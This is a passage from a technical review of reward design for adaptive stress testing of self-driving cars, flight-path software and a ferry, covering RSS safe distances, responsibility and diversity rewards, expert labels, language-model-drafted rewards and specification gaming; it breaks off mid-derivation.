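Take a car at 12.5 metres per second (45 km/h) behind one at 11.1 (40 km/h). Suppose that the response time is one second, that cars accelerate at up to 0.1g, and that both brake at 0.7g, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 13.0 metres before it starts to brake and another 13.2 while braking. The front car covers 9.0 metres, so the safe gap is about 17 metres. Other assumptions give very different answers for the same two cars:

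| Assumptions | Safe gap in metres |
|---|---|
| No response time | 2.4 |
| Response time of 0.8 seconds | 14.2 |
| Response time of 1 second | 17.3 |
| 1 second, and the front car can stop instantly | 26.2 |
| 1 second, and ice limits both cars to 0.1g of braking | 42.8 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because cautious ones cover more real situations but can make a car so defensive that it blocks traffic. Engineers can also estimate some of them. *SafeCast* (2025), a paper on predicting traffic movements, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds on highways and infers limits on acceleration and braking from recorded driving.

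When the gap is shorter than the safe one, the situation is dangerous and the rules prescribe a proper response. During the response time, the car may accelerate at no more than the limit. After that it must brake at the required rate until the gap is safe again. A similar formula covers sideways gaps. Two road users are in danger of colliding only when both gaps are unsafe, so the required response depends on which gap became unsafe last. The car must brake if it was the gap ahead, or stop moving sideways if it was the sideways gap.

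Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car never hits another from behind if it always responds properly and the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than the formula assumes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds formal proofs that the safe-distance conditions are optimal. Collisions can still happen because the proof of safety assumes that other road users follow the rules too, as the introduction *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out. A car that has followed the rules is not responsible for such a collision.

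### Responsibility in the failure test and the reward

Corso, Du and colleagues applied the rules about gaps to the crosswalk with one pedestrian. Their program labels the car's behaviour at every time step as proper or improper and computes $f_{\text{imp}}$, the fraction of improper steps. The search uses this fraction in two places.

A collision counts as a failure only if $f_{\text{imp}}$ is above a threshold $f_{\text{crit}}$, so a collision that was not the car's fault is treated like a safe crossing. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a collision in a 50-step run counts only if the car behaved improperly for at least six steps.

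In the reward, the improper share replaces the distance between car and pedestrian. The formula appears in print as

$$R=\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run ends in an at-fault collision}\\ -\alpha-\beta f_{\text{imp}} & \text{if it ends in any other way}\\ -\mathcal{M}(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is larger for more unusual disturbances. In the original reward, with distance in place of $f_{\text{imp}}$, $\alpha$ was 10,000 and $\beta$ was 1,000.

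Corso, Du and colleagues trained one search agent with the original reward and another with the responsibility reward, drew 1,000 runs from each, and kept the collisions. The car was blameless in most of the collisions found with the original reward. Typically, the pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car, whose response was proper because it had slowed down and was not moving sideways. With the responsibility reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most it did so for more than a quarter of the run. It typically failed to stop for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

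This is decent evidence that the search can find what the rules define as fault. It is weaker evidence that engineers would learn more from these failures, because the experiment measures success by the same improper share that the reward uses. In the last example, the search agent chose sensor noise that caused the collision. That is a fair test of the whole car, but the collision is less clearly a fault of the driving program, which was the system under test and may have responded sensibly to false readings. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), a critique of RSS, stresses that the rules need correct measurements as well as correct physics.

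The experiment also used a response time of zero, because the simulated car reacted without delay. Corso, Du and colleagues warn that such settings affect which failures the search finds. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, because a longer response time makes a situation dangerous at a larger gap but also gives the car longer before it has to brake.

### The sign of the improper share

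The printed reward contradicts its stated aim. Corso, Du and colleagues assume that runs with a larger improper share $f_{\text{imp}}$ are more likely to end in a collision, so the reward for a collision-free run should rise with $f_{\text{imp}}$, but in the formula it falls. With the original constants, a run in which the car drives perfectly earns −10,000 at the end, while one in which it behaves improperly a fifth of the time and narrowly misses the pedestrian earns −10,200.

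The likely cause is that the improper share replaced distance without a change of sign. Subtracting distance makes sense because it is large when a run is far from failure, but the improper share is large when a run is close to failure, so it should be added.

This may be only a misprint, with the right sign in the code. It is hard to tell from the results, because the wrong sign would have a limited effect. An at-fault collision earns zero at the end and every other run loses at least 10,000, while the improper share changes the reward by at most 1,000. Once the search agent had found some at-fault collisions, it would favour them with either sign. Before that, the wrong sign would steer it toward runs in which the car drives well. The formula should read $-\alpha+\beta f_{\text{imp}}$.

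Even then, the improper share guides the search poorly, because a step counts as improper only when a collision is already imminent. Every run in which the car stays out of danger has a share of zero and earns the same final reward, which brings back the sparse-reward problem that miss distance was meant to solve. Keeping the distance and adding the improper share to it would probably be better. Another option is to compare the actual gap with the safe gap, since that comparison changes throughout the run. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) uses the RSS safe distance as one of the metrics in its search agent's reward.

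Engineers can also define responsibility without traffic rules, by asking whether a better system would have avoided the failure. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes such a method for systems with a learned part, such as an image classifier. Engineers run one search with a simulated classifier that is always right and another with one that performs as badly as possible. Failures that happen even with the perfect classifier can't be blamed on the real one. The conditions worth studying are those where the system is safe with the perfect classifier but fails with the bad one, because the classifier's mistakes matter only there. The method needs no definition of fault, but engineers have to be able to replace one part of the system, so the system is no longer a complete black box.

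### Paying for failures that differ

For variety, Corso, Du and colleagues reward a failure for being unlike earlier ones. Their program divides each path into $n$ consecutive segments and replaces each segment with its average position. If these positions are $p_1,\dots,p_n$ for one path and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for another, the dissimilarity of the two paths is the average distance between matching positions:

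$$D = \frac{\lVert p_1-q_1\rVert + \dots + \lVert p_n-q_n\rVert}{n}.$$

For example, two parallel paths 2 metres apart have a dissimilarity of 2. A run that ends in failure receives $\gamma$ times its average dissimilarity to the best failures found so far. Safe runs still lose reward according to distance, which guides the search toward a first failure. The constant $\gamma$ controls how strongly the search favours failures that look new over failures that are likely.

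The test had two cars and two pedestrians. The pedestrians started 3 metres from the centre of the lane, on opposite sides, and the cars approached from 20 and 37 metres away at the speeds in the example above. A run failed if the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. Tree search ran for the same number of iterations with each reward and returned 25 failures each time.

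| Type of failure | Original reward | With dissimilarity bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the car | 0 | 4 |
| Car and pedestrian, caused by the pedestrian | 25 | 15 |
| Car and car | 0 | 6 |

In the four failures that the car caused, it did not brake enough and came too close to a pedestrian on the crosswalk. In the six failures with two cars, the second car followed the first too closely. Both patterns may reflect real weaknesses in the driving program, and the search found them without any rule about fault. The counts are small, though, and the other 15 of the 25 failures are still of the old kind.

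The averaging may be one reason for this. Suppose the search has found ten nearly identical failures of type A and one of type B, 6 metres away. A repeat of B has an average dissimilarity of about 5.5, because ten of the eleven earlier failures are 6 metres from it. A new type of failure halfway between them, 3 metres from each, scores only 3. The search would therefore score higher by repeating B than by finding something new. Measuring the distance to the nearest earlier failure would fix this, since the repeat would then score zero and the new type 3.

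Positions are also an imperfect measure of variety. One programming error can cause collisions all over the crosswalk, and different errors can cause collisions in the same place. Engineers want to find failures with different causes, but variety of causes is harder to measure.

Du and Driggs-Campbell developed the approach further in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019), again using tree search in a crosswalk scenario. They argue that similar failures help little in judging whether a car is roadworthy, because it can face so many kinds of accident. The survey by Corso and colleagues describes a broader alternative, rewarding coverage of the whole space of disturbances. One measure of coverage is the radius of the largest region that contains no tested point. Rewarding coverage doesn't depend on earlier failures, but it also leads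 to tests in regions where nothing goes wrong.

### Weighting failures by severity

Ordinary AST gives every failure the same reward, so it distinguishes a scrape from a full-speed crash only by likelihood. Moss and colleagues tested flight-path software and let the miss distance keep falling past the failure threshold. An error of 100 feet in the length of a turn, ten times the limit, gives a miss distance of −230, and one of 10,000 feet gives −691. Larger errors therefore receive larger rewards, and the hundredfold bonus for failures increases the difference.

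The search found severe failures. Its mean miss distance over all 5,000 runs was −923, which corresponds to an error of about 100,000 feet. The worst failure it found had an error of about 970,000 feet, but the worst of the five failures that random sampling found was nearly as bad, at about 790,000 feet. Moss and colleagues did not test the search without the severity weighting, so it is unclear how much the weighting contributed.

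A large error in a turn's length also does not necessarily put the aircraft in great danger. In one failure, the software produced a turn that ran about 3 nautical miles past its intended end. Moss and colleagues say engineers would have to simulate each case with the full flight-management system, including the aircraft's dynamics and its guidance and control, to find out what such an error would do in flight. Severity is easier to score when harm depends directly on something the simulator already computes, such as the speed of a car when it hits a pedestrian.

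The same experiment raises doubts about how plausible the failures are, because the likelihood term can only be as realistic as the probability model behind it. A specialist chose the model for the direction and distance between waypoints, with an average distance of 50 nautical miles, while the wind model came from weather records. Many failures occurred because the simulator had placed two identical waypoints in a row. The waypoint model made this unlikely but possible, and routes from the real navigation database never caused a failure. Developers might reasonably fix such a bug anyway. Some failures that only AST found were more interesting, because the waypoints were close together but not identical.

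### Penalties for breaking traffic law

Specialists can also state directly what the other road users may do. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated driver to obey a ranked list of rules while trying to make a self-driving car crash. In one test, the simulated driver tried to merge into the self-driving car's lane from the left. Without further rules, it could always cause a crash by steering into the car's side, so Qin and colleagues required it to be ahead of the car when it merged.

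Their reward comes at the end of a run. If the driver obeyed every rule, it earns the robustness of the crash, meaning how far the self-driving car violated its own requirement. Qin and colleagues keep this number between $-\rho_{\max}$ and $\rho_{\max}$. If the driver broke a rule, the reward is

$$-M\rho_{\max},$$

where $M$ counts the most important rule that it broke and all the rules ranked below that one. With three rules, breaking the least important costs $\rho_{\max}$ and breaking the most important costs $3\rho_{\max}$, whatever happens to the others. A lawful run therefore never scores below an unlawful one, and the driver cannot make up for breaking an important rule by obeying several minor ones.

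In the merging test, 71% of runs ended in a collision after 106 training runs, and about 76% after 371. In a second test, the trained driver drove in front of a car with automatic cruise control and had to keep its speed between a very low minimum and the speed limit. It caused a collision in about 55% of runs. So even with the rules, there were still many failures to find, at least against these fairly simple controllers.

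Lawful behaviour is not always plausible, however. A driver who brakes almost to a standstill on an open motorway may stay within both speed limits, but few people drive like that. Conversely, real people speed, cut in and cross in the wrong place. A self-driving car has to cope with many of these offences, and RSS requires a car to avoid an accident when it safely can, even if someone else has taken the right of way. A penalty for every broken law would steer the search away from these situations. A probability model fitted to recorded behaviour handles them better because it penalises common offences lightly and bizarre ones heavily.

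### Filtering before or after the search

An obvious objection to a relevance term is that it favours failures somebody expected, when one reason to run a search is to find unexpected ones. This applies whether a specialist writes the term or a language model writes it for a particular type of accident.

The responsibility reward shows that the worry is justified. Corso, Du and colleagues used only the rules about gaps, leaving out the rules about poor visibility and about avoiding any accident the car safely can. This matters because the crosswalk program is known to ignore pedestrians until they step into the road. If the car then brakes hard enough, its response is proper under the gap rules, even though a careful driver would have slowed down earlier. Corso, Du and colleagues show a collision much like this, which their stricter failure test would discard because the car behaved properly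 at every step, braking strongly before its front corner hit the pedestrian.

The surroundings can also cause a failure that is nobody's fault. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* warns that conditions can make a situation unsafe even when every vehicle has followed RSS. In the numerical example, the safe gap between two cars grows from 17 to 43 metres when they reach ice. The rear car may brake as hard as the rules for ice require and still hit the car in front. A filter based on fault would exclude this collision, although engineers could prevent it by making the car slow down when ice is likely.

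Engineers can instead search for all failures and apply the filter afterwards. This keeps every failure they find on record, and if someone changes the response time from zero to one second, a program can relabel the saved runs without simulating them again. If the filter were inside the reward, the same change would require a new search.

But filtering afterwards only works if the search has found relevant failures. In the two-car test, the car caused none of the 25 failures found with the original reward, so a filter for at-fault failures would keep none of them. Running the search for longer might not help much, because it had settled on one type of failure. In the test with one pedestrian, the original reward did produce some at-fault collisions, so a filter would have kept a few. If one failure in fifty is relevant, engineers need about 200 failures to get four relevant ones. That is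 practical for the flight-path software, where the search produced thousands, but much less so where each failure takes hours of simulation. A filter can also remove duplicates, but it can't add types of failure that the search never found.

A compromise is to keep the failure test broad, save every failure, and use relevance only to decide which failures get a higher reward. Blameless collisions could then score above safe crossings but below at-fault collisions, instead of counting as safe. This would also give the search agent a useful intermediate step, since a small change in timing may turn a blameless collision into an at-fault one. The agent may keep returning to the easier collisions, though, so it seems sensible to use part of the budget for a search with the strict reward and part for one with no relevance terms.

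## Getting a reward from experts with little time

Every reward described so far needs a specialist's time. Most teams can get a specialist for only a few days, so they need to know which kind of help improves the search most per hour of that time.

### What a specialist can supply

Specialists can help define a reward in five main ways. In the first two, they explain what they know, and in the other three, they mostly apply it.

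| Contribution | What the specialist must already know | When it is feasible |
|---|---|---|
| A formula | Which quantities signal danger and how to weigh them | The simulator can compute those quantities |
| A formal requirement | Exact limits and time windows | The requirement already exists in writing and someone can check the translation |
| Labels on states | What danger looks like at a single moment | A person can judge a snapshot in seconds |
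| Preferences between runs | Which of two runs came closer to failure | A video shows what matters and the specialist has time for many comparisons |
| A review of drafts written by a language model | What a relevant failure looks like | The team can afford to train a search agent on every draft |

A basic reward formula needs little expert input. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel used AST to test the collision-avoidance software of a self-driving passenger ferry in Trondheim, Norway. In the simplest version, the simulator's designer supplied a failure test, the likelihood of each step and a distance to failure. The search agent only picked random seeds, so the tester needed to know almost nothing about ships. In a second version, the agent saw every vessel's position and steered the other vessels directly, which took more domain knowledge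 to set up. In 50,000 runs each, the simple version found 4,035 collisions and the second found 4,493, about 11% more, though the counts do not show how many of the collisions were different.

Even these basic parts needed a specialist's judgment. Most of the first failures were other vessels ramming the ferry while it stood still, so Vatle and colleagues changed the failure test to require that the ferry be moving. Their distance measure also has a weakness, because it averages the distances when there are several vessels. One vessel at 10 metres and another at 190 average 100 metres, while two vessels at 80 metres average 80, so the second situation scores as closer to a collision. Using the distance to the nearest vessel would fix this, and a specialist who saw the two situations side by side would probably notice the mistake within minutes.

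Tuning a reward formula takes longer than writing one. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a search for collisions on a simulated highway. The reward includes 30 for a valid failure and otherwise deducts a fifth of any shortfall from a safe following distance. Somebody had to choose both numbers and the braking model used to calculate the safe distance. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), researchers behind eight publications explained how they had designed rewards for training self-driving cars. All eight teams wrote a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until training produced a satisfactory driver. Each adjustment may take a specialist ten minutes, but testing it requires a full training run.

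Specialists can spend less time on a reward if others do the preparation. In a study for *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts could start writing rewards for simplified driving tasks after ten minutes of learning a set of features, because the features had been prepared for them. They then revised the rewards over four rounds.

Formal requirements avoid most of this tuning because robustness follows automatically from the formula, but the formula is hard to get right. Grosu (2021), in *DeepSTL*, calls the steep learning curve of translating plain English into logic a major obstacle to wider use. Checking a finished translation is also hard. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people requirements in signal temporal logic for a simple game of capture the flag. For each requirement, participants had to decide whether every plan that met it would win, some could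 lose, or no plan could meet it. They were right 45% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing.

The participants also tended to approve requirements that they should have rejected, which is the more dangerous error in safety work. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. The test was harder than the task in a failure search, because participants had to consider every possible plan. People did better in an earlier study that asked only whether a single run met a requirement. A specialist should therefore check a requirement by looking at runs that barely pass and runs that barely fail, instead of reading the formula.

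Experts have to explain the least when they only give preferences, but learning a reward from preferences alone takes a very large number of them. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) note in *ICPL* that even a reward for pressing a button can take more than 10,000 comparisons, which is over four weeks of full-time work at one comparison a minute.

How good a judgement has to be depends on how it is used. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 learned rewards for robots and concludes that the harder a system optimises against a reward, the more faithful the reward needs to be. Picking the best of six runs requires only a roughly correct ranking, but training a search agent on the same score for millions of steps gives it many chances to exploit mistakes in the score.

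### Learning danger from labelled states

Labels suit specialists who can recognize danger but could not define it. The main experiment using such labels in failure search is in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023). The system under test was a neural network that drove a car on a simulated three-lane highway with 40 vehicles. Its goal was to drive fast without hitting anyone.

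The search agent controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car. At each step, every vehicle could change lanes to the left or right, accelerate, brake or carry on as before. That makes $5^8$, or 390,625, possible disturbances per step. A realistic probability model would have to capture how eight drivers react to one another, so Du and Driggs-Campbell dropped AST's likelihood term and replaced it with a learned score for danger.

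They built the score in four steps:

1. Collect runs, some from random simulation and some from a search with a simple distance reward, which produces more dangerous moments.
2. Cut the runs into single states and have people label each one as dangerous or not. A state consists of the car's action, the actions of the eight vehicles, and the positions and speeds of the five vehicles nearest the car.
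3. Balance the two kinds of label and train a Bayesian neural network on them. The weights of such a network are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, so it can give a different answer each time it processes the same state.
4. During the search, pass each state through the network several times. The average answer $\mu$ estimates the probability that a person would call the state dangerous, and the variance $\sigma^2$ measures how unsure the network is.

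The reward in print is

$$R=\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run ends in failure}\\ -\infty & \text{if it ends without failure}\\ (1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu+\sigma^2 h(s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $h(s)$ is the distance to the next vehicle ahead in the same lane and $\beta$ puts the two scores on a similar scale. When the network is sure, the reward depends almost entirely on the learned score. When it is unsure, some of the weight moves back to the hand-written heuristic.

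This is sensible, but it shifts less weight to the heuristic than it seems to, because numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. Even if half of the network's outputs are 0 and half are 1, the learned score keeps 75% of the weight. With a more typical standard deviation of, say, 0.2, the variance is 0.04 and the heuristic gets only 4%. Multiplying the variance by four would give the heuristic all the weight when the variance is at its maximum.

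Du and Driggs-Campbell also trained networks on data sets of different sizes. Performance levelled off after a "reasonably tractable" number of labels, which they do not state in the text. If a label takes five seconds, a specialist can produce 720 in an hour. But neighbouring states in a run look almost the same, so 720 labels from 200 runs are much more informative than 720 from ten.

### Danger in the car's own estimates

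Another option saves expert time by using no labels. The driving network had learned to estimate the value of each of its five actions, which is the total reward expected after taking that action. Du and Driggs-Campbell tried a reward equal to the value of the best action minus the average value of all five. This reward treats a state as critical if choosing an action at random would be much worse than choosing well.

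They point out two ways this fails. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, with vehicles on both sides. Carrying on has a value of 10, and each of the other four actions has a value of −10. The average is −6, so the state scores 16, although nothing dangerous is happening. If a crash is unavoidable and every action has a value of −10, the state scores zero despite the danger. The score measures how much the car's choice of action matters, which isn't the same as danger. Calculating it also requires access to the network's estimates, so the car can no longer be treated as a black box.

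The rewards were compared by the share of states in each search's failures that the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules classify as unsafe. The car's own estimates raised this share only slightly over the distance heuristic. The labels raised it more, with the median rising from 21% to 32% in one of two starting configurations and the distribution also moving upwards in the other. One failure from the label-based search was examined in detail. It included both following too closely and cutting in, with smaller gaps and higher speeds than in the comparison runs.

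### What the danger reward pays for

The reward gives the search agent a positive amount at every dangerous step and nothing for the crash itself. If $\beta=10$ and each state in a series has $\mu=0.9$ and $\sigma^2=0.01$, the agent earns about 8.9 per step, ignoring the small contribution from the heuristic. It earns 45 in total if the car crashes after five steps and 267 if it crashes after 30. The agent therefore earns the most by keeping the car in danger for as long as possible and causing the crash at the last moment.

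The penalty of $-\infty$ stops the agent from skipping the crash altogether. In practice the penalty must be finite, because tree search averages the rewards that follow each choice, and a single $-\infty$ would rule out a branch forever. With a large finite penalty, the agent still has an incentive to crash the car, but also to delay.

A search that prolongs danger will produce failures with a larger share of unsafe states, and that share is what the comparison measured. Its rise from 21% to 32% shows that the labels changed the kind of failure in the intended direction, but not that the search found failures sooner or found more of them. Du and Driggs-Campbell assume that a crash is more informative if more unsafe behaviour comes before it. That is plausible for a car that tailgates for ten seconds and then crashes, but less so if the search agent is just hovering around the car to collect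 reward.

Replacing $\mu$ with $\mu-1$ in the formula would remove the incentive to delay. A clearly dangerous step would then carry almost no penalty, and a safe step would carry a penalty of up to $\beta$. This would encourage the agent to reach danger quickly without encouraging it to stay there.

The heuristic, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead, also has a problem. The formula adds it, so a wide gap earns more than a narrow one. The general AST reward that Du and Driggs-Campbell give earlier subtracts its heuristic, so the minus sign was probably left out in print, as seems to have happened in the responsibility reward. If the code also had the wrong sign, the baseline search favored crashes with a wide gap ahead, and beating it would be much less impressive.

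### Choosing between drafts from a language model

Alternatively, a language model can draft the code for the reward function, so the specialist only has to judge the behaviour that results.

Yu and colleagues developed a version of this for ordinary robot tasks. A language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes six reward functions. The system trains an agent on each and makes a video of the result. A person picks the best and worst videos, and the model uses those choices to write six new reward functions. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

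Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds take 45 comparisons, and the final choice takes four more, for a total of 49. On the harder tasks, with a simulated person making the choices, this method did better than older methods that learned from 15,000 comparisons.

Most of the saving in experts' time comes from the language model's training. On several tasks, the best of 30 reward functions it wrote without feedback did nearly as well as those written with feedback. A simulated humanoid scored 8.39 at running when volunteers' choices guided the model and 8.31 without feedback. Human choices mattered more where no simple measure of success existed. On the task of making the humanoid jump like a person, 17 of 20 judges preferred the version a volunteer had guided.

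Participants had to wait several hours between rounds while the new agents trained. Some tasks are also impossible to judge from a video. For example, viewers can't tell whether a robot dog is following commands if they can't see the commands. A failure caused by a sensor error would be impossible to judge unless the video showed the sensor's readings.

### Drafted rewards for at-fault accidents

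Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to failure search in *AED*. They wanted to find different kinds of accidents that were the tested car's fault: collisions during left lane changes, collisions during right lane changes, and rear-end collisions.

GPT-4o wrote six reward functions for each accident type, and a team of two or three hostile vehicles trained on each function. A person then watched the accidents and chose the best and worst functions, using written criteria for when the tested car was at fault. One of the best functions checked that the tested car had been changing lanes to the left, limited how sharply the hostile vehicles could steer and accelerate, and then tested whether the car was at fault.

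These drafts still produced many irrelevant accidents, so Qiu and colleagues added a filter. They sorted the recorded runs into those that showed the intended type of at-fault accident and those that did not. A second network then learned a reward $\hat r$ that gives the first group higher totals. If $A$ and $B$ are the totals for two runs, the network's probability that the first run is the better example is

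$$P=\frac{e^{A}}{e^{A}+e^{B}}.$$

If one run's total reward is 2 higher than another's, it has an 88% probability of being ranked as the better run. Training raises the probability that the good run ranks higher in each pair of good and bad runs. The hostile vehicles then train again with both rewards, and lose reward when the network recognises the wrong type of accident. In one highway test, 37% of runs with only the drafted reward ended in the intended accident and 62% were irrelevant. Adding the filter raised the share with the intended accident to 89%.

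The baseline was VDARS, an earlier method for which experts wrote the rewards by hand. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in an at-fault accident of the named type, averaged over three driving programs and two sizes of hostile team.

| Road and accident type | Expert-written reward | Drafted reward, no filter | AED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, left lane change | 51 | 83 | 96 |
| Highway, right lane change | 14 | 74 | 79 |
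| Highway, rear-end | 1 | 50 | 65 |
| Roundabout, left lane change | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Roundabout, right lane change | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Roundabout, rear-end | 7 | 7 | 11 |

AED won 31 of the 36 comparisons behind these averages. The expert-written reward won four, all on the roundabout, and neither method found anything in the remaining one.

These numbers overstate AED's advantage, however, because it trained a separate team for each accident type, while VDARS used one reward for all of them. If the VDARS figures come from the same teams, as the description of the experiment suggests, they should be added together. VDARS would then have caused an at-fault accident in about 66% of highway runs, compared with an average of 80% for AED's specialised teams. On the roundabout, VDARS would have caused more, with 18% compared with about 10% for AED. AED's teams may also have caused accidents of other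 types that the table does not count. The results suggest that drafted rewards are good at producing a chosen type of accident, at least on a highway, but the evidence that they produce more accidents overall is weak.

Over three rounds of training, AED found close to three accident types, while VDARS usually found one or two. But each AED round targeted a type named in advance, so a fourth type that nobody had thought of would not have appeared in the results.

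The method of Qiu and colleagues spares experts from writing and tuning the reward formula. The paper says it designs rewards without human experts, but people still described the simulator, wrote the criteria for fault and judged the videos, and the filter could learn only the distinctions those criteria made. This leaves specialists with the questions that matter most, which seems a good use of their time. The method also needs much more computing, because six drafts for each of three accident types means training 18 hostile teams in a single round. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a review of 91 studies, lists heavy computing demands among the common limitations of such methods.

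### Two common faults in drafted rewards

Reward functions drafted by a language model tend to go wrong in a few recognisable ways. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in small puzzle worlds where an agent must, for example, find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent receives no reward until the end, so the reward is sparse, as in a failure search.

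Two faults recurred in the drafts. The first, called reward flooding, occurs when small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One draft gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. Du and Driggs-Campbell's danger reward has the same structure, although people wrote it. The second fault is an error about how the simulator works, such as confusing the number for "turn left" with the number for "move forward".

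The repair procedure trains an agent on the draft reward function for 500 short runs and checks the results against simple rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the function probably rewards the wrong behavior. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the agent succeeds less than 10% of the time, the reward is probably too weak to guide the agent. The language model then receives its old code, the results and the diagnosis, and writes a new version. It does this up to three times.

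The table gives success rates in percent on two puzzles, including versions of the procedure that leave out some of the feedback.

| Reward | Key and door | Key in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Payment at the goal only | 2 | 12 |
| One draft | 58 | 31 |
| Repairs using the results alone | 69 | 12 |
| Repairs using the results and a list of common faults | 88 | 71 |
| Repairs using the results, the list and a diagnosis | 98 | 87 |
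| Written by hand | 100 | 29 |

Simply asking the model to try again helped little or not at all. Most of the gain came with the list of common faults, and the extra benefit of the diagnosis was too small to distinguish from chance.

That suggests giving the model the list at the start. Wang and colleagues tested this with three language models, which also received a complete description of the simulator. First drafts were much better. Those from Claude Opus 5 solved 91% and 84% of the two puzzles, rising to 99.9% of both after repair. None of the six differences between first and repaired drafts, one for each model and puzzle, was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The rewards that the agents trained on no longer contained errors about the simulator. The language models cost about $9.50 for the whole comparison, so the specialist's hour is far more expensive than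 the drafts. That hour is probably best spent describing every variable precisely, including its units and meaning.

The repair rules are less suited to failure search than to the puzzles. A search agent succeeds when it causes a failure, and a mature system may not fail once in 500 runs. A good reward that steadily brings the system closer to failure would then look the same as a flooded one, with a high reward and no successes. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried the procedure on simulated running, where no run counts as a success. The warning appeared in every round, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Before the first failure, it would be better to check whether the smallest miss distance is still falling.

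### Spending ten hours of a specialist's time

Suppose a team is testing lane-changing software for highway driving. It can train a dozen search agents overnight in its simulator and has ten hours with a specialist in traffic accidents. The times below are rough guesses, but the figure of 49 comparisons per accident type is not.

| Hours | The specialist's work | What the computers do next |
|---|---|---|
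| 1 | List the quantities that matter, with units and limits, and say which collisions are the car's fault | A language model turns the notes into code for the failure test |
| 1 | Agree on a simple miss distance, scaled by the safe gap | The first search runs overnight |
| 2 | Watch about 40 failures and near misses and correct the failure test and the miss distance | The second search runs overnight |
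| 3 | Describe two accident types that the search has missed, and choose between drafted rewards for them | Twelve agents train each night for five nights |
| 3 | Examine the failures that the searches found | |

The simple formula comes first because it takes little effort and gives the specialist something to criticise. Vatle and colleagues discovered only after running a search that their failure test counted collisions with a stationary ferry, and a search will probably reveal a similar mistake here. Drafted rewards come later because the team then knows which accident types are missing. Two types need 98 comparisons, or a little over an hour and a half at one a minute. The specialist spends the rest of the three hours describing the accidents and the criteria for fault. The five rounds take a working week, but the specialist spends only about 20 minutes a day on comparisons.

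If the miss distance keeps failing to match the specialist's judgment of which near misses were serious, and the specialist can't say why, the team should use the three hours planned for drafts to collect labels instead. At five seconds per label, that would yield about 2,000 labels, which the team should spread over a few hundred runs. The team should also use the corrected form of the danger reward, so that the search agent has no reason to delay the crash.

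If training a single agent takes days, drafted rewards are impractical, because even one round needs six agents for each accident type. The team should use those hours to work on the formula instead, testing each change on saved runs before starting another search. If the car's requirements already exist in temporal logic, the hour set aside for miss distance can go to reviewing runs that barely pass or fail them.

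## When the search earns reward without finding failures

Even when a team uses its specialist's ten hours well, the search can score highly without finding any failures. This is usually called specification gaming, where the search agent scores highly on the written reward without doing what the reward's author wanted. It is an ordinary risk of heuristic rewards because they give credit for getting close to a failure, and a search can often get close without finding one.

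### Four premises behind a heuristic reward

The case for using a heuristic reward rests on four premises:

1. Nearness predicts failure. Small changes to a high-scoring safe run produce failures more often than small changes to a low-scoring one.
2. Nearness still predicts failure under optimisation. The prediction holds for the unusual runs that a search produces by pushing the score up, as well as for ordinary runs.
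3. Failure pays best. A failure earns more in total than any near miss.
4. The search can learn from the reward within its budget.

If all four are true, a search that increases the score should reach a failure, provided one exists. But any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

Nearness can be a poor predictor of failure from the start. Straight-line distance, for example, can rank a safe pass overhead as closer to failure than a real near mid-air collision. More often, nearness predicts failure well until a search optimises it. Suppose that in randomly generated traffic, cars come close mostly because the one in front has braked. Closeness is then a good predictor, since slightly harder braking might cause a crash. But a search agent rewarded for closeness can also achieve it in other ways, such as driving slowly alongside the tested car, which may not make a crash any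 more likely.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes the same problem in rewards for training self-driving cars. Of the 19 publications it reviews, 13 use rewards that include hints about how to drive as well as measures of good outcomes. One penalises every lane change, which would also discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Such hints can speed up training but lower the best performance the car can reach, and a designer may notice only the faster training.

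If a near miss earns more reward than a failure, the highest-reward policy produces near misses, and a longer search or a better optimiser will only settle on them more firmly. If failure does earn the most reward but the reward for nearness leads the search elsewhere, the highest-reward policy still finds failures and only the early guidance is misleading. More searching could then help, though perhaps not within the budget.

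### How large the failure bonus has to be

The AST reward of Lee and colleagues shows how a best policy can be wrong. Here are two possible runs with a failure bonus $R_E$ of zero:

| Run | Log-likelihood | Distance penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | −100 | −120 | −220 |
| Failure | −260 | 0 | −260 |

The near miss wins by 40, so the search prefers it until the bonus exceeds 40. In general, if $L_{\text{near}}$ and $L_{\text{fail}}$ are the two log-likelihoods and $d$ is the miss distance, the failure wins only if

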